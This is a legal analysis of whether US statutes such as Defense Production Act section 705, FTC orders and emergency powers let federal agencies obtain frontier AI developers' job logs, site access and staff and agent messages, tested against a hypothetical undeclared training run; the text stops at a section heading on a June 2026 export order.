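# Legal authority for government inspection and monitoring of frontier AI developers' compute and communications

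## What inspection and monitoring involve, and why the legal basis matters

Government inspection and monitoring of frontier AI developers is how public authorities find out what the companies that train the most capable AI models are doing internally. It covers compute and communications. Compute is the chips and computing work used to train and run models, and engineers usually count the work in operations. Communications include messages between employees and messages that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) send to staff and to other agents.

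Regulators want access to developers' compute and communications for different reasons. A training run, one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model, occupies thousands of chips for weeks and draws metered electricity, so outsiders have something physical to check. Messages can show why the run took place, who approved it and what the people in charge knew about its risks. Inspectors of banks, mines and nuclear plants gather comparable information under statutes specific to those industries. The European Union has passed a statute for AI. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so an official who wants this information from an AI company must first work out whether any existing law lets them demand it. If none does, the company can legally refuse.

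### Five kinds of access

It helps to separate government access to AI developers' information into five kinds, because different companies hold the information and each kind exposes something different. Public debate often treats "oversight" or "access" as a single thing that a government either has or lacks. Older statutes are more specific. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lists reports, record-keeping, inspection of premises and sworn testimony separately.

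Periodic reports are statements that a company must file on a schedule, covering for instance the compute it has used, the models it is training and any safety incidents. The developer holds the underlying facts and writes the report, so the regulator learns what the developer measured and chose to include. Cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, could report their largest customers, and chip makers could report their largest sales. A regulator with all three sets of reports could check them for discrepancies. If it has only the developer's report, much of the value comes from having the company commit itself in writing, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

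A one-off demand for records covers documents that already exist. Agencies make such demands through compulsory process, a legally enforceable order such as a subpoena. The most informative records about compute are job logs, in which a chip cluster's scheduling software automatically records when each job started and stopped, how many chips it used, and which account launched it. A developer that runs its own cluster holds these logs. A cloud provider that rents out whole machines may hold only billing and allocation records, because the customer's scheduler runs inside the rented machines. The chip maker knows where it shipped the hardware but little about what happened to it afterward. Even a complete log may show that 60,000 chips worked on one job for forty days under a name that means nothing to an outsider, but not whether the job trained a new model or produced data for an old one.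 Operators delete logs, so a power to demand them is much more useful if operators must also keep them.

Entry to premises depends on whoever controls the site, who can admit or refuse inspectors and may be the developer, a cloud provider, or a landlord who leases space and power to one of them. Inspectors on site can count and identify the chips, see how cables connect them, read the power meters and question the technicians. They cannot tell by looking which program is running, since racks that answer customers' chatbot queries may look the same as racks that train a new model. A visit also covers only the day it takes place.

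Continuous monitoring of compute removes that last limit. The regulator, or a device it trusts, receives a stream of measurements, such as how busy the chips are, how much data passes between them and how much power they draw. The data-centre operator holds most of these measurements and the developer's software holds the rest. Chip makers could come to hold some too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That is a private measure to support export controls, and a chip's location does not reveal its workload. Full monitoring could reveal a large run and its approximate size while the run was still under way. It would also expose the pace and timing of a company's research and, at a shared site, the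 activity of customers who are not under suspicion.

Access to communications is the most revealing and most intrusive of the five. A developer usually controls its staff email and chat accounts, though an outside messaging service may store the contents on its servers, and some conversations are only on employees' own phones. Messages between AI agents tend to be in the developer's logs when the agents run on its machines, and with another company when they run elsewhere. An agency that reads such messages could learn that managers knew about a run and chose not to mention it. It would also see legal advice, complaints about colleagues and many details of people's private lives. US law applies different rules to interception, which is acquiring the contents of a message during transmission, and to obtaining stored communications, which are messages a provider holds after they are sent.

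### The running example

This report tests each legal power against a hypothetical case. A federal agency suspects that a frontier developer has carried out, or is still carrying out, an undeclared training run in a data centre of 100,000 chips. It wants the job logs for the period, entry to the site, and the messages staff and agents exchanged about the run. "Undeclared" means only that the developer has not told the agency about the run; whether any law required it to is one of the questions to be answered. The agency has grounds for suspicion but no proof of a crime. The case leaves open whether the developer owns the building or rents it from a cloud provider, because the answer determines who receives the agency's demand.

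A site this large could finish a training run within weeks. Suppose each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, and that the run achieves a third of that in practice. Then 100,000 chips would complete about 3 × 10^24 operations a day and pass 10^26 in about five weeks. California's 2025 law on frontier developers counts a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model. Newer chips would need less time. A quarterly report could therefore arrive after the run had ended, and inspectors who spent two months in court over a right of entry might find the same chips being used to serve customers. They could still learn what had happened from the logs and messages, if somebody had kept them.

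Each of the agency's three requests involves a different kind of access, and a power that covers one does not necessarily cover the others. A statute that lets the agency demand business records may give it no right to enter the building, and a right of entry may not extend to the contents of a chat server inside.

### Where an agency's power comes from

An American agency has no general right to look into private business, and can compel only what Congress has authorized by law. Congress wrote this rule into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies work. The provision, now section 555(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, bars an agency from issuing, making or enforcing any process, reporting requirement, inspection or "other investigative act or demand" except as authorized by law. This wording covers all five kinds of access. It applies as soon as an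 agency sends a demand, so an official may not send one without authority and hope the company complies. When a demand is lawful, section 555 lets a person who must appear before an agency bring a lawyer, and lets a person who must hand over data keep or buy a copy.

The leading case against a President using an executive order to fill gaps in the statutes is the US Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to shut down the steel industry, and President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress, which did nothing. The companies sued, and the government argued that the President had inherent power to avert a national catastrophe. The Court ruled against him. Justice Black wrote for the majority that presidential power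 "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No statute authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. The President's general executive power and command of the armed forces did not authorise it either, because the order made new policy for private industry, which is the job of Congress. Black added that Congress's power to adopt the same policy was beyond question.

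Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has influenced later courts more than Black's opinion. Jackson thought that presidential power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when the President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on theory. Presidential power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways for the government to take over industrial property, and Truman had used none of them.

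Suppose the President ordered officials into the 100,000-chip data centre without a statute. His lawyers would want to place the order in the twilight zone because Congress has never dealt with inspections of AI developers. They could add that looking at logs takes much less from a company than running its factory. They could also cite Jackson's willingness to give the President wide latitude when he turns the armed forces against the outside world, an argument that would be stronger if the agency suspected a foreign government was behind the run. The developer's lawyers would reply that Congress has legislated on investigative demands in general, in section 555(c), and has granted inspection powers industry by industry, so the order conflicts with a scheme Congress chose. The developer seems to have the stronger argument. Black's reasoning rested on who had made the rule, so it would also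 apply to a milder rule made by the President. Jackson also refused to extend his latitude for military command to a President who turned it inward on a lawful domestic dispute. Still, *Youngstown* concerned the seizure of property, and its holding does not directly settle how far a President may go in gathering information.

An executive order can direct officials to use powers that Congress has already granted, and it can set up arrangements that companies are free to join. Neither creates new power over companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, stays within these limits. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under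 section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Since the framework concerns models, it would not give the agency in the example the logs, the building or the messages. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded in *Kicking the Tires* that no statute offered a secure basis for the President to force developers to submit models for vetting. Their question was narrower than the one here, and demands for logs, entry and messages need a separate search of the statutes.

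Congressional committees can issue their own subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues report that the committee chairs who will take over in January have promised many investigations. Those subpoenas serve the committees' inquiries and do not give an agency a right to demand anything.

### Three questions to keep apart

An inspection can be unlawful even if a statute authorises it. Jackson noted that if a court strikes down an act that Congress authorised, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. If Congress told inspectors to enter any data centre at any hour without a warrant, the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, might still stop them. A demand that satisfies the Constitution can also violate another statute. For instance, federal law on stored communications restricts what a messaging service may hand over to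 the government, and an agency's general power to subpoena records does not override those restrictions.

Each kind of access therefore raises three questions: whether the government has the power to obtain it, whether using that power is constitutional, and whether another law forbids it. The questions call for different legal materials, and a favourable answer to one is no evidence about the others. Much confusion in the debate comes from mixing them, as when someone argues that an agency could impose a reporting duty now because there is no constitutional objection to one, without asking whether the agency has the power to do so.

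The company's agreement does not settle all three questions. If the developer in the example invites the agency in, the agency hardly needs a power to compel. But the developer can consent only on its own behalf, and it may not be able to waive legal protections that belong to a cloud provider's other customers or to an employee with a private account. A company may also agree under pressure. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how the White House asked the AI developer Anthropic in the spring of 2026 not to widen access to its Mythos model. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, noted that the government had no specific authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. In his account, the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

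### The position in December 2026

Federal access to frontier developers now depends mainly on their agreement. No general federal statute lets officials inspect a developer's sites, monitor its compute or read its messages. The review framework under the June order is voluntary, and on 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking the President to publish it, in a letter on the website of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September, but it created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that would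 require incident reports and outside verification, was still waiting for a hearing. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues relay a *Politico* report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

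## Checking whether existing US law already gives the power

An official who needs access to an AI developer's records today would look first at section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and it also lets the President put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders and pay for new production capacity. The Biden administration has already used the information power on AI developers. If section 705 does not provide the access needed, the official could turn to the investigative powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection, or to a few emergency statutes.

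### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) authorizes the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", and take sworn testimony. It also confirms that the President may collect information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

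Few federal statutes grant so many kinds of access in one sentence. This wording alone would let the agency in the example make all three of its requests, because job logs are records, the data centre is premises, the chips are property, and the messages that staff and agents left on the developer's own servers are "other writings". The agency could also order the developer to keep its logs from now on.

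The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to the enforcement or administration of the Defense Production Act. The section therefore gives no general licence to investigate companies. The President must also issue regulations to ensure that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before they start, and that no federal agency already has adequate data. The power belongs to the President, so any department that uses it must show that the President has delegated it. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated it to the Commerce Department, among others.

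In the example, the agency has no breach of the Defense Production Act to enforce, because nothing in the Act requires a developer to declare a training run. The agency would have to present its demand as part of administering the Act, for instance by saying that it needs to know how much training capacity the country has and what it is used for. That explanation is plausible for a questionnaire sent to every large operator, but much less plausible for a demand that asks one company who approved one job.

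The Act's definition of national defense helps the agency. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress has added to this list several times. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used the expanded definition to subsidise industries they favour. A model that could attack power grids or help defend them fits the current wording fairly easily.

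If a company refuses a section 705 subpoena, the government must apply to a federal district court, which can order the company to testify or produce documents after a hearing and can punish disobedience as contempt. That procedure does not mention admitting inspectors. To get them into a building, the government would more likely use section 706, under which a court can order compliance with any provision of the Act.

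Willful refusal is also a crime. According to PolicyRisk, a website that republishes the Code with plain-language notes, the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The general federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for misdemeanors of this grade to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the threat of prosecuting an executive is probably a stronger deterrent.

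The section also protects the information companies hand over. If the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

### From industry surveys to AI reporting

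For decades the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, has used section 705 mainly for surveys. It picks an industry that matters to defense, sends companies a mandatory questionnaire on topics such as sales, suppliers and staff, and writes an assessment of the sector's health. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo covering eleven groups of statutes, cites a 2022 assessment of the information technology supply chain as a recent example and reports that BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing in defense production.

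When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush criticized even these surveys, saying that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark has no legal force, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges, but it shows how he understood the normal limits of the power.

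President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training activities and the security around them, on who held the model weights (a trained model's numerical values), and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own definitions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

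The order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section, but its wording and later Commerce statements pointed to section 705. Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. It published no details of those first demands, so outsiders could not tell exactly what it had asked or which companies had answered.

BIS published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 that would have turned these demands into a regular system. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring or possessing a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A cluster would have counted if its machines were linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The company would then have had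 30 days to answer BIS's questions on the subjects in the executive order, plus other information about the safety and reliability of the models or risks to national security. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would cross the thresholds.

The 100,000-chip data centre in the example would sit almost exactly on the cluster threshold with H100-class chips, and well above it with newer ones. Under the proposed rule, a run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a notice to BIS. The notice had to cover plans for the next six months, so BIS might have heard about the run before it began. BIS would have received a short notice and then written answers, but the rule gave it no access to job logs or messages and no right to enter the data centre.

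BIS justified the rule as an extension of its industry studies. It reasoned that defense manufacturers were starting to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many American companies could make the models and whether the models were reliable and secure. This argument matters for any later attempt at such a rule because it links AI reporting to the purpose named in section 705.

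President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. BIS had not finalized its rule, and no federal rule now requires the developer in the example to declare its run. Section 705 and the BIS regulations for ordinary industry surveys did not change, so a President could order AI reports again under Section 705 as long as it was in force.

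### Whether AI reporting fits the statute

No company challenged the 2023 order in court before its revocation, so the legal argument took place in public debate. Critics quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, including Republican officials and libertarian commentators, argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. The memo calls these objections "legally dubious", and the statutory text supports that view. A reporting duty does not stop a company from training models, and section 705 does not require a declared emergency, whatever conditions apply to other parts of the Act.

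The duration of the reporting duty is harder to defend. As the memo also points out, earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. Section 705 allows the President to "require such reports" and sets no time limit, so its text could permit a standing duty. But the sentence about industry studies describes work that an agency begins and finishes, and a court that looked to decades of practice would see many surveys and one short-lived exception. The contents of the reports raise a similar problem. Although a question about cluster capacity resembles one about factory capacity, a question about red-team results is closer to safety regulation, a subject on which Congress has not legislated.

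Ball and Frazier were more pessimistic in *Kicking the Tires*, but they considered a duty to hand over a model for testing before release, whereas the Institute considered a duty to supply information, which section 705 expressly mentions. Government lawyers could call a model "property" and a test an "inspection", but a power to hold back a product until officials have tested it goes well beyond anything BIS has done with its surveys.

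In the example, the strength of the agency's claim depends on what it requests. A demand sent to every comparable operator for logs showing how many chips were used for large jobs would have a good chance of success. A demand to enter the site rests on clear statutory text but has little modern practice behind it. The request for messages is the weakest, because a conversation about whether to tell the government about a run reveals almost nothing about the country's capacity to produce AI for defense.

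### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a fixed date under section 717 unless Congress postpones it. A copy of that section on PolicyRisk lists four sections that survive the date, and section 705 is not among them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has extended the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years at a time.

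Recent extensions have been much shorter. A 2019 law extended the Act to 30 September 2025, and Congress then let it lapse for about six weeks during a government shutdown. In November 2025, a stopgap funding law revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense authorization act, passed in December, extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

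The latest extension moved the sunset date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It was part of a funding bill that the Senate substituted for the text of a bill renewing trade preferences for African countries. Section 2004 of the Senate version, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), makes the change. The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

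What happens after that depends on a crowded session at the end of this Congress. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a lawyers' briefing from late October, said Congress might pass full-year funding, another stopgap into early 2027, or a mix of the two, and did not rule out a partial shutdown. By 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) also described the defense authorization act, which carried last December's extension, as uncertain. Another short extension would fit the recent pattern but is not guaranteed.

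A lapse would not necessarily end the information power at once. Section 705 lets the President collect information "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". On one reading, the President keeps the power for two years after a lapse, since those words would otherwise have no effect. On the opposing reading, section 705 expires with the rest of its title, because Congress listed the sections that survive and did not include section 705. On a middle reading, the President could use the two years to wind up business under the Act, such as checking records on old contracts, but not to open new inquiries. A government that sent the developer its first demand after a lapse would invite a lawsuit on this point.

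If the Defense Production Act lapses, companies may no longer have to answer demands that an agency sent beforehand. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* quotes a clause that protects the carrying out of any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the termination date. That language fits an agreement better than a questionnaire, which a company receives without agreeing to anything. The government has a stronger case for punishing a company that refused before the lapse, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before it expired.

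The lapse in autumn 2025 lasted about as long as the run in the example would need to pass 10^26 operations. A reporting system that rested only on section 705 could therefore stop operating for the period when regulators most needed it.

The Pentagon's one fallback is section 4818 of Title 10, *Data collection authority of President*, which repeats the language of section 705 almost word for word, including reports, subpoenas and inspection of premises. It has no expiry date. But the information collected must serve particular chapters of Title 10 that deal with the defense industrial base, so the Pentagon could more easily use the section to study suppliers of AI to the armed forces than to police a commercial laboratory.

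### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act for five years, would narrow section 705 while raising its penalties. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. Davidson also tried to attach it to the House's defense authorization bill by submitting an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

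The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705 of the DPA. The President could then collect only what is "necessary" to enforce or administer the DPA, and a court would have less reason to defer to the President's judgement of what is necessary. Information collected for industry studies would have to be "essential". The maximum fines for refusing to answer and for leaking would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

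A new subsection in the bill would bar the President from using section 705 to obtain "sensitive personally identifiable information", defined as personal information whose loss or disclosure could cause an individual substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Almost any large collection of staff messages contains such information. In the example, the agency could still ask for job logs and entry, and perhaps for messages between AI agents that mention no one's private affairs. It could hardly ask for the staff chat channel unless the developer first removed the personal details, which would let the developer control what the agency saw.

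The Act now exempts its regulations from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act and sets its own comment period of at least 30 days. H.R. 7688 would restore the ordinary rulemaking requirements. It would also send every civil challenge to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so the government would not face contradictory rulings from different district courts. Overall, the bill would make section 705 a firmer basis for surveys of computing capacity and a weaker one for investigations of conduct.

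### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's powers have no expiry date, and it has already used them on major AI companies. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission order companies to file "annual or special" reports and to answer questions in writing about their organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the Commission sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and its staff published a report on the findings a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

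The word "annual" gives the FTC an explicit basis for requiring recurring reports, which section 705 lacks. The Commission used it in the 1970s for its Line of Business program, which required several hundred of the largest American manufacturers to report their financial results by product line each year. The companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the program in 1978. The FTC could plausibly rely on that precedent to ask a few frontier developers to report each year how much compute they use and for what. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get White House clearance before it asks the same questions of ten or more companies, but there are fewer than ten frontier developers.

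The FTC would use a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, to obtain records and messages. The demand must concern a possible unfair or deceptive practice, or a possible antitrust violation. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a demand of about 20 pages in which the FTC asked OpenAI how it trained its models and handled complaints about false statements. In November 2023 the commissioners voted to authorise such demands in AI investigations for ten years, so that staff need less preparation in each case. A company can ask the Commission to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the Commission has to go to court to enforce it.

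The FTC is looking at the AI industry again. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. In such an inquiry the FTC can use voluntary requests, section 6(b) orders or civil investigative demands, and the companies' legal position depends on which it uses. They may decline a voluntary request, but they risk daily fines if they ignore a section 6(b) order.

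To use a civil investigative demand in the example, the FTC would need a theory of harm that fits its statute. A developer's silence about a training run does not by itself harm consumers. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had publicly promised to disclose large runs, or to test models of that size before using them, and had broken the promise. It could then investigate whether the statement misled people in a way that affected their choices. It could ask for logs to show that the run took place and staff messages to show what managers knew. Without a public promise, the theory would be weak, and the FTC would have to use a section 6(b) study instead.

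The FTC has no general power to inspect a data centre. In antitrust matters, its agents may examine and copy a company's documents at reasonable times. This could bring them onto the premises to read files, but it does not let them count chips or check cables. Other agencies cannot simply use the FTC's powers either. The FTC may share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes, but a national security office seeking general information about AI training would not obviously qualify.

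### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President regulate transactions that involve foreign property after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The President may also require any person to keep full records and provide complete information, under oath, about a transaction or property interest that the Act covers. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but several over cyberattacks and foreign technology have continued for years.

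This Act is useful to the agency only when a foreign interest is involved. If a foreign company had rented the chips, or the agency suspected that the trained model was meant for a foreign military, the government could ask for records of the deal. If an American developer trained a model on its own machines for its own use, the agency would have to rely on some incidental foreign interest, such as an investor's stake. Congress also denied the President power to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, so the Act is a poor way to obtain staff messages. Export controls also require a foreign connection, since they apply to what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals.

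Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President no useful power to monitor data centres. After proclaiming a war, a public peril or another national emergency, the President may close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Computer chips emit radiation, but the devices must be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, which rules out a rack of processors. The section also contains no power to demand reports or records. The Institute for Law & AI placed it among the less promising authorities.

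### How courts would read a broad claim

Two Supreme Court doctrines would shape any lawsuit over these statutes. One is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic and political significance. A merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency rule that would have pushed the country's electricity supply away from coal. The agency had based the rule on a rarely used provision of an old statute, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program.

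A developer could point to similar facts here. The Commerce Department would be using a 1950 provision, which it had used mostly for surveys, to supervise a technology that did not exist then, while bills for AI reporting had stalled. The government would reply that the scale is very different. The environmental rule would have reorganised an industry at a cost of billions, whereas a quarterly report from 15 companies costs little and forbids nothing. Congress also put the words "reports" and "inspection" into section 705 itself. The government's reply seems right for reports and a single inspection. The developer's argument would be stronger if officials used the reports to pressure companies, for example by telling them to delay a training run until the government was satisfied with their answers.

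The Court returned to the question in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, where six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs. He had said much the same about national security in a 2025 case on telephone subsidies.

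This division makes it hard to predict how the doctrine would apply to AI. Three justices would apply it to an emergency statute, three seem to prefer to do without it, and three are reluctant to use it where national security is at stake. A developer that called section 705 a major question might therefore struggle to win five votes, unless it persuaded some of the dissenters that reports from American companies about their own models are a domestic matter. It might do better with the method of the six-justice majority, which read the emergency statute's list of powers and asked whether tariffs were on it. Section 705 does list reports, records and inspections, which helps the government, so the dispute would move to whether the demand serves "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act.

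The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court would form its own view of whether AI safety reports belong to the administration of the Defense Production Act. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still find an agency's long-standing and consistent view persuasive. The Commerce Department could point to such a view that section 705 supports surveys, but its view that the section supports indefinite AI reporting dates only from 2023 and did not outlast the administration that adopted it.

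*Loper Bright* does leave room for discretion that Congress itself grants. The Court acknowledged that some statutes give an agency a choice, often through a word like "appropriate", and that a judge must then find the outer limits of that choice and check that the agency reasoned its way through it. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". Once a court accepted that a demand served the purposes of the Act, these words would give the President considerable freedom over how much to ask for and how often. H.R. 7688 would delete both phrases, which would hand that judgement to the courts.

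### The powers applied to the example

The table sets out what each existing power could do for the agency's three requests, leaving constitutional and privacy limits aside.

| Authority | Access it reaches | Access it does not reach | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705, Defense Production Act | Job logs, entry and messages in the developer's own files, if the demand serves the purposes of the Act; strongest for logs, weakest for messages | Live interception of messages; an investigation with no link to national defense | 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it; the two-year tail is open to dispute |
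| Section 4818, Title 10 | The same kinds of access, for studies of the defense industrial base | A commercial run with no connection to defense supply | None |
| FTC section 6(b) orders | Written answers about the run, including annual reports on compute | Entry to the site; continuous data | None |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Job logs and messages in the developer's files, if they bear on a suspected unfair, deceptive or anticompetitive practice | Entry to inspect the chips; a run that misled no one | None |
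| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Records of a foreign party's dealings or property interest in the run | A purely domestic run; most staff messages | Each emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it |
| Section 606(c), Communications Act | None of the three requests | Job logs, entry and messages | None; the President must first proclaim an emergency |

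## Access by agreement or under pressure

When no statute authorizes an inspection, officials can still ask a developer for access. They need no legal order if the developer agrees to open its records or facilities, and the developer can offer things that a subpoena rarely reaches, such as a working copy of an unreleased model. The developer can also withdraw its consent. Federal officials have relied on such agreements throughout 2026, though one company agreed only after the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to its best models.

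### What a company's consent can open

The Fourth Amendment lets officials search without a warrant if someone with authority over the place or the records agrees. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the agreement must be voluntary, but that officials need not tell people they may refuse. Judges decide whether the agreement was voluntary by looking at all the circumstances. That case concerned a police search of a car, but courts apply much the same test to searches by regulatory inspectors.

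A developer that consents to an inspection can limit its scope. Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), consent covers what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange, so consent to a count of the developer's chips does not allow inspectors to copy its chat server. The developer can also attach conditions or end the visit early. If it ends the visit, the inspectors need a warrant or some other power to stay, but they can generally keep and use what they have already seen.

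A company usually cannot consent to a search of somebody else's private space. The Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not let police into a tenant's house, and in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not let them into a guest's room. Similarly, a firm that leases out space in a data centre can hand over its own power bills and floor plans, but it probably cannot admit inspectors to the locked enclosure where a tenant keeps its machines.

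The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company can leave things out. Lying to a federal agency is the same crime in a friendly briefing as in a compulsory report, but omitting something is usually not a crime, because prosecutors who allege concealment generally have to show a legal duty to disclose. A developer could therefore describe five training runs and not mention a sixth. An agency can narrow this gap by asking for a signed statement that the list is complete, since a knowing omission would then make the statement false. The company may decline to sign, but the agency would learn something from the refusal.

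Consent given under pressure may be invalid. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers search her house after they told her they had a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that giving way to a claim of legal authority is not consent. An agency that cited section 705 of the Defense Production Act for a demand the section doesn't cover would risk the same result. A threat to do something lawful, such as applying for a warrant on good grounds, usually doesn't invalidate consent. The remedy is modest because judges exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly from criminal trials. An agency that only wants to know what happened therefore loses little if a court later finds the consent invalid.

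### The June 2026 export order

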